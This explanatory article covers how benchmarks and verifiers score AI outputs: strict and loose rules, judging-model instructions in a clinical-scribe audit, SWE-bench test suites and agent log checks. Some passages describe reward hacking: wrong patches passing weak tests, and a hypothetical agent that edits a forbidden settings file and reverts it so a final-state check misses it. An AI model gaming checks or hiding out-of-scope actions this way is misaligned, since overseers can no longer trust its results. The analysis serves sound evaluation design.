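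The number of prompts and the treatment of bad output also vary. Artificial Analysis and Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* use a 294-prompt version of IFBench, while Liquid AI uses all 300. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports strict and loose scores at both levels but gives zero to any response that is incoherent or in the wrong language. Its loose scores can therefore be lower than the strict scores Google's code would give the same responses.

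Other benchmarks use "strict" and "loose" differently. In *MaXIFE* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, a response gets a score from 0 to 1 on each instruction. The loose score is the average of these, while the strict score counts anything below 1 as 0 before averaging. Scores of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 give a loose score of 50% and a strict score of 25%. *SciIF* (2026), which tests constraints on scientific answers, uses its loose setting to check whether low scores come mainly from missing explanations. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), "Strict-IF" covers constraints that code can check and "Loose-IF" covers constraints such as tone and role, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure the effect of lenient scoring.

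### Other ways to loosen a rule

**Text normalisation** converts responses to a common form before comparing them, for example by lowercasing them or removing punctuation. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), which adapts IFEval to other languages, describes the loose check as a kind of normalisation. The test for safe edits applies here too. Lowercasing is harmless when searching for a keyword, but it makes a rule about capitals impossible to check. Removing punctuation lets every response pass a comma ban. Removing accents can change a word, as in Portuguese, where "avó" means grandmother and "avô" means grandfather.

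*CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, keeps IFEval's edits because models put headings before compliant answers or leave stray formatting after them. That is a good reason to remove headings and stray formatting, but not to delete the first and last lines regardless of what they contain.

**Numeric tolerance** can be absolute or relative. For a target t, an absolute tolerance a accepts a value x if |x − t| ≤ a, and a relative tolerance r accepts it if |x − t| ≤ r|t|. The two match at only one size of target. If a prompt asks for 100 words, a tolerance of 5 words and a tolerance of 5% both accept 95 to 105. If it asks for 10, the absolute tolerance accepts 5 to 15 and the relative one accepts only 10. If it asks for 1,000, the absolute tolerance accepts 995 to 1,005 and the relative one accepts 950 to 1,050. When the target is zero, a relative tolerance accepts only zero. Programmers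 can avoid these very narrow ranges by accepting a value that falls within either tolerance.

One IFBench constraint sets how much of the response's text should overlap with the request. The check measures the share of three-character sequences they have in common and accepts anything within 2 percentage points of the target. This absolute tolerance is 4% of a 50% target but 20% of a 10% target, so the check is proportionally much more lenient for low targets. Numerical answers need a similar tolerance to allow for rounding. With an absolute tolerance of 0.001, for example, an output of 1.3334 passes when the exact answer is 1⅓. Answers that are equal but written differently are a further problem for mathematics verifiers.

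**Edit distance** is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. A check can allow for typing errors by accepting any text within a set distance of the required one. This works poorly for formatting. The bold cake sentence is four edits away from the required one because it has four extra asterisks, while "P.S. I do hate the cake" is only three edits away because changing "like" to "hate" takes three substitutions. Any limit that accepts the bold sentence therefore also accepts the hostile one. If the program removes the bold marks first, an exact comparison accepts the bold sentence and rejects the hostile one.

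**Answer extraction** determines which part of the output the check judges. A model's written-out reasoning may contain commas or thousands of extra words, so Liquid AI and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* both remove it before scoring. Extraction can also be strict or lenient about where the answer appears. A strict rule may accept only text after a marker such as "ANSWER:", which gives false fails when a correct answer lacks the marker. A lenient rule may take the last number in the response, which can pick up a number that was never meant as the answer.

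*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows how much a model's rank can depend on the scoring method. It scored twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, once with strict extraction and once by asking another model whether each answer was correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 18.7 points under the judging model and rose from tenth place to first, while LLaMA-3.3-70B gained only 4.9 points and fell from third to tenth. The strict score is the relevant one when software has to parse the answers. Neither score is a perfect measure of which model knows the regulations best, because strict extraction penalises correct answers in the wrong format and the judging model makes mistakes. The change in rank therefore can't be attributed to extraction alone.

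## Checks by a judging model

Evaluators use a judging model when a constraint concerns tone, topic, compliance with a policy or the omission of something important. Suppose a company forbids its support assistant to give legal advice. A program can search the answers for words such as "sue" and "liable", but "you'd probably win in small claims court" contains neither. Deciding whether that sentence is legal advice requires understanding both the sentence and the purpose of the policy.

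Omissions are especially hard to catch because the judge has to work out what the response should have contained before it can notice a gap. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judging models on clinical notes. The models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, where guessing scores 0.5, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when the notes had a fact missing. Having the model list the facts from the consultation and then look for each one in the note helped, but a pipeline that did this still caught only 24.6% of the notes with an omission, while wrongly flagging 2.7% of the clean ones.

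A fixed rule's tolerance is visible in its code, but a judging model's tolerance depends on the wording of its instructions, their guidance for uncertain cases, the choice of model, and how the evaluator combines verdicts if there are several judges.

### The scribe audit

Fox and colleagues measured all of these in an August 2026 audit of AI scribes, products that write up a doctor's consultation as a clinical note. They ran 142 simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes.

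Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times for possible errors, and 5,898 candidates passed its filter for importance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then judged each candidate against the full note and transcript, and GPT-5.4 decided when they disagreed. This panel confirmed 618 errors, and 31.3% of the notes contained at least one.

The judges had to refute a candidate error "if at all defensible" or if they were uncertain. They were not to count paraphrases, normal documentation conventions, justified inferences or anything clinically immaterial as errors. To find out how much the result depended on this wording, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 review a sample of 115 notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, again under a second instruction. This time, the model had to decide whether a reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.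 The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

| Judge | Instruction | Candidate errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Refute if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Refute if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Refute if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Confirm if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

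The new wording changed the verdict on 902 candidate errors, each time from refuted to confirmed. It cut Claude Opus 5's pass rate, the share of notes with no confirmed error, from 72.2% to 3.5%.

The paper calls the first instruction strict and the second lenient, but their effect on the notes is the reverse. A judge following the "strict" instruction counts an error only when the proof is strong, so it is more lenient towards the notes than a judge following the "lenient" instruction, which counts errors readily. The paper's labels for the judges have the same problem. Claude Opus 5 is labelled "harsher" and GPT-5.5 "gentler" because Opus 5 refuted more of the alleged errors, but for that reason Opus 5 also passed more notes.

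An instruction about what to do when unsure can be misread in the same way. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, GPT-5-Pro checked whether 200 model outputs followed the formatting instructions in their prompts. The researchers told it to fail an output if it was uncertain, and it failed 37. They then read ten of the fails and ten of the passes, and all 20 outputs complied. Some of the other 27 fails may be real violations, but the judge's 82% compliance rate is probably too low. This default and the one in the scribe audit both sound cautious, but this one fails the response in cases of doubt and the other passes it. An evaluator can avoid confusion by writing "if unsure, pass the response" or "if unsure, fail the response".

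### Which scribe verdicts were right?

Fox and colleagues say that neither 27.8% nor 96.5% is the true rate, because nothing outside the study settles which standard is right. They did ask two clinicians to review samples of the candidate errors without knowing the panel's verdicts:

- A physician who is one of the paper's authors reviewed 21 errors that the panel had confirmed and judged 20 of them genuine. The physician also judged genuine all nine candidates in the sample that the panel had refuted.
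- An independent clinician reviewed different candidates and judged genuine all 12 that the panel had confirmed and all four that it had refuted.

These results suggest that most of the errors the panel confirmed were real, but that it also let through errors that clinicians would want to count. On the cases they saw, both clinicians applied a standard closer to the second instruction.

The samples are too small to support many further conclusions. The 95% confidence intervals for the confirmed errors run from 77.3% to 99.2% for the physician and from 75.8% to 100% for the independent clinician. The 13 refuted candidates came from the 1,697 that the panel had rated important but refuted, so they don't represent the panel's refusals in general. The clinicians rejected only one of the 46 items they saw and may have tended to accept whatever error they were shown. However, when the physician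 reviewed ten omissions that the panel had refused to count, they agreed with eight of the refusals and gave no verdict on the other two.

The physician had also designed the judging panel. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, and the study took place there. According to the paper, none of its authors' commercial products were used in the measurements.

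The wording of the instruction also changed which errors counted. In the sample, the panel confirmed 4.3% of the candidates about text under the wrong heading, while Claude Opus 5 confirmed 88.5% of them when given the second instruction. A judge that considers whether anyone could excuse misplaced text tends to reject these candidates, while one that considers whether a reviewer would want the text moved tends to confirm them. Across all 5,898 candidates, the panel confirmed 32.2% of the alleged errors in doses and measured values but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions. A judge can check a dose against the transcript, but whether a note should have mentioned a fact is a matter of opinion.

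Some of these opinions belong in the specification. GPT-5.5 reviewed 40 of the refused omissions and found that the panel had refused ten of them because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. But a doctor who looks under "Allergies" may miss an allergy mentioned only in the patient's history. Unless the instruction says whether a mention elsewhere is enough, the judge has to decide, and two judges may decide differently.

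Even the order of the scribes changed. The panel confirmed the largest share of candidate errors for Scribe C, 4.5 times the share for the best scribe. Under the second instruction, the share was largest for Scribe B, at 1.2 times that of the best. The researchers decline to rank the scribes, partly because two received audio and the third received a transcript.

Another study, which Fox and colleagues cite, found a similar effect on a different product. Its researchers worked for a vendor of clinical documentation software. When they reclassified reasonable clinical inferences as supported by the consultation, the share of content flagged in the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%.

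### Choosing and combining judges

Changing the judge can change the result even when the instruction stays the same. GPT-5.5 flagged about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5, although the share of candidate errors it confirmed was only 8.4 percentage points higher. Each note had about eleven candidates on average, and one confirmed error was enough to flag it, so a small difference between the judges on individual errors became a large difference in how many notes they flagged. The same happens with any response that must meet many constraints.

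Models also differ in how easily they accept a response with no content. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which the response was a single symbol or a generic opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B passed 80.6% of these responses, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Upgrading the judging model halfway through a series of tests may therefore raise or lower measured compliance even if the model under test hasn't changed.

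When a check uses several judges, its strictness also depends on the rule for combining their verdicts. In the full scribe audit, the two main judges both confirmed 423 errors and disagreed on another 812. Counting every error that at least one of them confirmed would have given 1,235, almost three times as many as counting only those confirmed by both. GPT-5.4 decided the disagreements, which brought the total to 618.

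Fox and colleagues found that the panel confirmed only one percentage point more of the sampled candidates than Claude Opus 5 did alone, and concluded that the instruction matters far more than the panel's design. This holds for the rule they used, under which the total stayed close to Claude's because GPT-5.4 agreed with Claude on 531 of the 812 splits. A rule that counted an error whenever either judge confirmed it would have changed the total much more.

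Adding judges reduces random mistakes only if the judges make different mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes, because the models tended to be wrong on the same cases.

### The evidence a judge receives

A judge can also pass a false answer when it lacks the facts that would expose the error. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant that searches a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 matching documents for 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". An answer stating that the archive contained exactly 20 such documents looked correct to anyone who saw only that report.

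Jeffries wrote false answers of this kind and showed each one to three judging models, first with the tool's incomplete report and then with a report that stated the missing details. For three types of missing detail, all three judges accepted all 30 answers with the incomplete report and rejected all 30 with the fuller one, so all 90 verdicts changed. For a fourth type, in which the fuller report labelled ID numbers to show what they referred to, acceptances fell only from 18 of 30 verdicts to 14.

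In a second test, asking judges whether an answer was correct, rather than whether it was supported, reduced false acceptances only when the judges had the facts they needed. They reviewed 46 false answers that research assistants had actually written, which gave 92 verdicts for each combination of question and evidence. With the tool's report alone, the judges accepted 96% as supported and 98% as correct. With the missing facts added, they accepted 61% as supported and none as correct. Since every answer in this test was false, the result doesn't show how many true answers the same setup would reject.

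### Do rules and judges err in opposite directions?

In the MATH-500 comparison described earlier, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the judging model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

A judge that leans towards accepting can still lower a strong model's score. With these error rates, a model that solves half the problems would score 44.8% under the rule and 58.7% under the judge. One that solves 90% would score 80.6% under the rule and 78.8% under the judge. The judge overstates the weaker model's score because it has many wrong answers to accept, but understates the stronger model's because there are few. The true gap of 40 points shrinks to about 20 under the judge, compared with 36 under the rule.

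This calculation assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate for both models, which may not be true. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one, presumably because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot.

The contrast between rules and judges has exceptions on both sides. The GPT-5-Pro audit found only false fails, as one would expect from its instruction. The model-based verifier mentioned earlier, with a false-pass rate of only 2.0%, also erred mainly by rejecting correct answers. Rules can be too lenient when they test for something that tends to accompany the right answer rather than for the answer itself. In one logic benchmark that Gupta and Joshi cite, models had to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether they labelled the examples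 correctly. One model passed up to 74% of the hard tasks by listing the labels. Such errors do more damage when the verdicts are also used as training rewards, because a model can learn to cause them.

Changing the prompt can switch the same judging model from too lenient to too strict. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on 820 responses, of which 391 met their instructions and 429 did not. With a plain prompt, GPT-4.1 wrongly passed 347 responses and wrongly failed 2. After an optimisation program rewrote the prompt to have constraints checked step by step, it wrongly passed 41 and wrongly failed 173.

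### Splitting an instruction between code and a judge

The same paper presents a remedy, a verifier called NSVIF, which uses a judging model only for the parts of an instruction that need one. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the instruction into separate constraints and writes a logical formula that combines them with "and", "or" and "not".
2. The model sorts the constraints into those that code can check, such as a word count, and those that depend on meaning, such as a positive tone.
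3. For each constraint of the first kind, the model writes a short Python program. For each of the second kind, it writes a prompt that asks a judging model about that constraint alone.
4. A logic solver puts the separate verdicts into the formula and returns a pass or a fail for the whole response.

The table gives results for five verifiers that all use GPT-4.1. False passes are shown as a percentage of violating responses and false fails as a percentage of compliant ones, both calculated from the paper's error counts. The true compliance rate is 47.7%.

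| Verifier | False passes | False fails | Observed compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, plain prompt | 80.9% | 0.5% | 89.8% |
| One judge, optimised prompt | 9.6% | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Three roles that debate the verdict | 27.3% | 15.3% | 54.6% |
| Separate constraints, all judged by the model | 18.9% | 12.5% | 51.6% |
| NSVIF: separate constraints, judged by code or the model | 5.4% | 4.6% | 48.3% |

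Optimising the single judge's prompt mostly reduced one kind of error but increased the other. NSVIF had the lowest rate of false passes and a low rate of false fails. The verifiers in the last two rows both split the instruction, but only NSVIF runs programs, so the difference between them shows how much the code contributes. Part of that difference comes from word counts, which GPT-4.1 tended to estimate instead of counting.

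GPT-4.1 had to copy each response into NSVIF's checking program. In all 23 of the remaining false passes, it changed the text while copying, and the altered version met the constraint even though the original did not. A verifier that passes the stored response directly to the program would avoid this error.

NSVIF needs a capable model. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, it misclassified at least one constraint in 508 of the 820 instructions. It then used code to check questions of meaning, for example by searching for the word "education" to decide whether a text was about education. The paper concludes that the plain judge did better here, with an F1 score of 66.6% against 37.3% for NSVIF. F1 combines the share of accepted responses that comply with the share of compliant responses accepted, so it ignores correctly rejected responses. A verifier that accepted every response would score 64.6%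 on this test. NSVIF still gave more correct verdicts, 60.4% against 54.1% for the plain judge, but neither was accurate enough to be much use.

The benchmark suits a clean split between code and judge because its only constraints on meaning concern tone and topic. The researchers chose these two because they leave the least room for disagreement, and left out qualities such as clarity and fluency. Splitting an instruction cannot settle what "clear" means, so a judge that is too strict or too lenient about clarity would have the same fault inside NSVIF.

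### Adjusting strictness inside the judge

In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (May 2026), Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, a different group from the one behind IFEval, changed a judge's strictness without changing its instruction. Their judges read mathematical solutions step by step and reported the first wrong step, or that every step was right. In the failures of one judge, Qwen3-8B, the researchers noticed that the written reasoning often just justified a verdict. The model repeated a faulty sum without recalculating it, or treated an awkward phrase as a mathematical error. They suspected that it was leaning towards a verdict before it wrote its paragraph about a step.

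To test this, they examined the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They had it judge the same faulty solutions 16 times each and kept those on which it sometimes found the error and sometimes missed it. They then averaged the hidden states at the paragraph break just before it correctly rejected the faulty step, and did the same for the cases where it wrongly accepted that step. Subtracting the second average from the first gives a direction, d, that points towards stricter judging. While the model judges a new solution, the method replaces the hidden state h at each paragraph break with

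h′ = ‖h‖ (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

Here α sets how strongly to push, and scaling by ‖h‖ keeps the overall size of the hidden state unchanged. The researchers built a second direction, towards leniency, from entirely correct solutions.

On one set of problems, pushing the judge towards strictness reduced the number of faulty solutions it passed as correct by 33.3%. Pushing it towards leniency reduced the number of correct solutions it rejected by 56.5%. These are the best results from trials of many layers and strengths on the same problems, so they may overstate the effect on new ones. The effect varied smoothly with α, so this method gives finer control than rewording a prompt.

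Pushing a judging model to be more critical of every solution, like changing the wording of its prompt, reduces one kind of error but increases the other. When Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, was prompted to be more critical on a set of competition problems, it located the error in 18.0% of faulty solutions, up from 12.8%. But it accepted 78.6% of correct solutions, down from 94.0%.

To ease this trade-off, the researchers added a small classifier that uses the hidden states to estimate whether the solution is correct before the judging begins. The method, VerifySteer, makes the judge stricter if the solution looks wrong and more lenient if it looks right, and leaves alone any paragraph break where the hidden state already points in the intended direction. On the same competition problems, it improved both results for FARE-20B, a model trained specially for evaluation. The model located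 the error in 37.3% of faulty solutions, up from 28.5%, and accepted 81.0% of correct solutions, up from 76.2%. Greater strictness alone could not have raised both, so the classifier must have added information about which solutions were right.

Qwen3-8B gained less from VerifySteer. The share of errors it located rose from 18.0% to 21.5%, while its acceptance of correct solutions fell from 78.6% to 76.2%. Both judges still failed to locate most of the errors. The researchers tested only step-by-step mathematics, where experts can mark the first wrong step, and not constraints such as tone or policy compliance. The method also requires access to a model's internal computations, so evaluators can't use it on a judge they can reach only through a company's interface.

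## Checks that run code or inspect an agent's actions

When a model writes a program, the usual verifier is a test suite, a set of inputs paired with the expected results.

### Test suites as verifiers

A test suite accepts every program that behaves correctly on the tested inputs, even if it fails on others. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the inputs (1, 2) and (3, 5). A function that always returns the second number passes, but it would fail if the suite also tested (4, 2). Adding tests can make a suite stricter but never more lenient, because a program must still pass all the existing tests.

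A correct program passes any number of tests if they all follow from the stated task. It can fail when a test requires something the task didn't specify. For example, if the tests call a function named "larger" but the task didn't name the function, a correct function named "maximum" fails.

Much of the evidence on both errors comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from reported issues in open-source Python projects. A model receives the issue and the project's code and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Hidden tests then check whether the patch fixes the issue and keeps existing behaviour intact. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, known as the reference patch, not every other patch that might work. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened in 2024 for clear descriptions and fair tests.

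### Missing tests

An early measurement of false passes used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Gupta and Joshi cite a 2023 study that enlarged HumanEval's test suite 80-fold, which lowered models' scores by up to 19.3–28.9%. Larger suites can also reject correct programs. For MBPP, a similar set of exercises, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of those accepted programs were wrong.

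*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). One task involved passing a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test tried only a password that was already text, so 25 patches that didn't convert other kinds of password to text had passed.

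The stronger tests also changed the order of the agents:

| Agent | Original tests | Strengthened tests | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 1st to 5th |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 2nd to 1st |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 3rd to 8th |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 4th to 3rd |

These rejections count as caught errors only if the new tests are fair. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the *SWE-ABS* researchers inspected all 500 tasks before their main evaluation and found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests. Otherwise, some agents would have lost points for solving the problem differently from the original developers.

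Tests can also leave part of a program unchecked. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a SWE-bench task whose reference patch updates two functions to keep them consistent. The developers' tests check the output of only one, so a patch that leaves the other wrong still passes.

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured how often a known-incorrect patch could be made to pass. This was possible on 22.4% of 49 sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks, and the rate rose to 57.8% with a stronger model. The paper's first version put the lower figure at 28.6%, which the survey by Gupta and Joshi quotes as 28.5%. Rajan corrected it after finding that, on three of the 14 tasks counted, the only patches that passed were correct fixes. The corrected rates still count a patch as incorrect if its behaviour differs in any way from the reference patch, and some of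 those patches may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences that appear on an input described in the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%.

Showing that a test suite can accept wrong patches doesn't establish how often models submit them. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of feature requests for existing projects, Rajan found that a wrong patch could be made to pass on 9 of 112 tasks (8.0%). Among 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, a strict review by language models confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. Another audit that Rajan cites, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. The two audits used different models, runs and rules for confirming an error, so an estimate of a verifier's false passes depends heavily on how strict the second check is.

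### Tests of unstated details

The best-known evidence of false fails is an audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions not requested in the description.

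In one task, models had to change a diagram tool so that it showed the types programmers write in their Python code. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. A patch that draws the right diagram but names the function differently fails before any test of its behaviour runs. Another task came from a patch that fixed three issues. The description covers only one of them but the tests cover all three, so models often made the requested fix but still failed.

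The 138 audited tasks are not a random sample. They are tasks that a capable model kept failing, and faulty tests are one reason for such failures, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark could be much lower than 59.4%. Still, the audit alone found serious faults in about 82 tasks (59.4% of 138), or about 16% of the benchmark.

Hidden requirements also give an advantage to a model that has already seen the answer. In one task from Django, a web framework, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only", which the description does not explicitly ask for. While solving it, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django introduced this parameter around version 4.1. A model without that memory could write an equally good solution and still fail the tests.

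Tests written by language models often have the same fault. When Rajan had a model write tests to repair weak suites, 65 of the 105 tests that returned a verdict (61.9%) rejected the reference patch. Some had plain bugs, such as an assertion that reversed a function's documented behaviour. Running each new test on the reference patch makes it possible to remove the ones that reject it, but the remaining tests may still fail to catch wrong patches. A judging model rated remaining tests as able to block the wrong patches they targeted, but in 16 of the 42 cases that could be settled by running the code, the test accepted the wrong patch.

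OpenAI initially recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, reported in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict and some task descriptions omitted requirements, but other tests covered too little of the requested feature.

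Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They call a task valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails, which in effect requires a sound and complete verifier. In 141 of the 480 faulty tasks, the main fault was that the tests enforced a requirement the instruction never stated. For example, one instruction told the agent to use a folder's name when an application had no other name, which gives "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removed the ending. They repaired the task by adding to the instruction that the ending should be removed.

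If the reference patch introduced a behaviour and a hidden test checked it, the engineers added that behaviour to the instruction. They did not describe how the patch worked. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the revised instruction. The team kept the revision only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

This procedure finds false fails, but running a correct solution doesn't show whether the tests would also accept a wrong one. In one task, the tests for a new cache, which stores data for later use, covered only its error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything passed. The engineers discarded 33 such tasks rather than write new tests for them. Rajan later sampled 100 of the 642 remaining tasks and found that a wrong patch could still pass the tests for 23 of them.

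### Passing tests and acceptable code

Even a thorough test suite checks only what a program does when it runs. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined what else matters to the people who maintain a project. Four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, including 265 that had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and one model, and METR's own staff reviewed the work.

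The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. Acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores after this adjustment, and about 35 points below without it.

Only part of this gap consists of false passes. Maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the issue or because they broke other code, and these were false passes. They rejected others for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions. Those count as false passes only if the constraint is to write a patch that the project would adopt, rather than just to fix the issue. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments.

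METR found few false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches for 27 issues that had failed the tests, and found valid patches for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure because the two studies examined different things. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing and examined whether their tests would reject correct solutions, while METR examined whether the tests had wrongly rejected these particular patches.

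### Final states and action logs

An agent that handles bookings or complaints changes a database as it works. A final-state check compares the resulting database with the expected one. A log check examines the record of the agent's messages and tool calls, often called a trace or trajectory, to test whether the agent followed the required procedure.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two agents that file the same dispute about an unauthorised bank transaction. The bank requires written confirmation, and under a US regulation it must tell the customer this and give the address to send it to. Only one agent does so, but a final-state check passes both because their dispute records are identical.

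*CXBench* has 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields. Of 840 runs across seven models, 69.3% reached the correct final state, but only 13.8% also passed the check of the log. glm-5.1 and deepseek-v4-flash each reached the correct final state in 77.5% of runs, but passed both checks in 21.7% and 13.3%, respectively. gpt-5.4 reached the correct final state in only 64.2% of runs, but passed both checks in 20.8%. Most differences between models were too small to be statistically significant.

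These figures depend on both a judging model and fixed rules. Of the 466 runs with a correct final state and a failed log check, the judge alone rejected 329. On 120 logs that an expert also reviewed, the published accuracy figures imply that the judge passed 10 of the 93 the expert failed, and failed 4 of the 27 the expert passed. The researchers had used the same logs to refine the judge's instructions, so the judge may do worse on new logs.

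The score also depends on which rules the logs are checked against. In the standard setting, software submits the case after the customer confirms it. When gpt-5.4 could submit cases itself, its combined score fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Rescoring the same logs without the rules about how to submit raised the score to 18.3%. Those rules therefore account for 17.5 points of the 20-point drop, and whether that part of the drop reflects bad conduct depends on whether the agent was supposed to leave submission to the software.

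A check that reads only the agent's final reply is weaker still. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, such a check overstated the success of four systems by 10.5 to 11.0 points compared with one that also examined the final state and the log.

Log checks can also enforce rules that nobody stated. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which extracts rules from an agent's instructions and uses judging models to look for violations in the log. In the paper's example, an airline agent cancels two duplicate bookings and gets full marks for the final state. AgentPex gives it 85 out of 100, partly because the agent wrote to the customer in the same message as a tool call, which its instructions prohibit. AgentPex also flags the agent for not looking up the bookings again after cancelling them, a step from a plan the tool had predicted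 for the task. Unless the instructions require that step, treating its absence as a violation is the same mistake as testing for an unstated function name.

*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that a conventional log records which tools an agent called and with what values, but not whether the agent told the customer the truth about the result. To check that, the verifier has to compare the agent's messages with the data the agent received.

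### An edit that the agent undoes

Suppose an agent is told to update a report without editing any files outside the "reports" folder. The report does not build, so the agent changes a line in a settings file elsewhere, builds the report and changes the line back. A final-state check compares every file outside the folder with a copy made before the run, so it misses the edit and passes the agent. A log check fails the agent because the log records the edit.

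Which verdict is right depends on the constraint:

| Stated constraint | Final-state check: pass | Log check: fail |
|---|---|---|
| "When you finish, every file outside the folder must be as you found it" | Correct pass | False fail |
| "Never change a file outside the folder, even temporarily" | False pass | Correct fail |

The first constraint suits a company that only wants to avoid unexpected changes in the finished work. The second is necessary if a running service reads the settings file every few seconds, because the temporary change could disrupt the service. The original instruction, "do not edit", literally forbids the temporary edit, so an evaluator who cares only about the finished files should say so rather than rely on a lenient verifier.

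Similar cases occur in practice. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), which studies a coding agent's activity records, describes an inspection and a compilation that touched a resource folder but left no net change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) gives the model that labels its logs a rule for one such case. If a task restricts an agent to certain folders, temporarily using the system's temporary folder is not a violation unless a required file ends up outside the permitted location.

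Each check can also enforce its constraint incorrectly. *ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of constraints on coding agents, can test rules against the log or against the final diff, which lists how the code changed between the start and end of the run. The restored settings file does not appear in a final diff. A log check may also miss the change if it looks only for the agent's editing tool and the agent used a typed command instead. Searching the log for the file's name would catch both methods, but would also fail an agent that only read the file. For the second constraint, an evaluator should therefore run both checks, because the final diff will still show a lasting change that the log check misses.

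Undoing a change can also leave traces that affect a later check. Dan and colleagues found a case in which an agent set its changes aside and then restored them. The source files were correct again, but Python had kept a compiled copy of the old code, and the verifier tested that copy. The researchers changed the verifier to delete such copies before running the tests.

### Design rules from *Multi-step SWE*

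*Multi-step SWE* sets out rules for preventing disagreements between instructions and verifiers. In each of its 69 tasks, a coding agent extends its own work over 5 to 15 steps and must pass every step to solve the task, so small verifier error rates add up. If a verifier had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each correct step, an agent that made no mistakes would still fail about 15% of eight-step tasks.

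The first rule is to derive the instruction and the verifier from a single source that already defines the correct behaviour independently of the benchmark. For a task about the programming language Lua, the source is the language's published specification, and the verifier runs the official test suite. For a task that moves an old web application to newer software, the source is the original application's behaviour, and the verifier replays recordings of it, adjusted only where the instruction specifies a change. The tests then check what the source requires rather than the particular choices made in one reference solution.

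The second rule is to check the program only through an interface that the instruction specifies, such as its commands, its network protocol or the format of its files. The test in the diagram task that OpenAI criticised breaks this rule by importing an internal function. A test that ran the diagram tool and looked for the types in its output would have accepted any working patch, whatever names it used internally.

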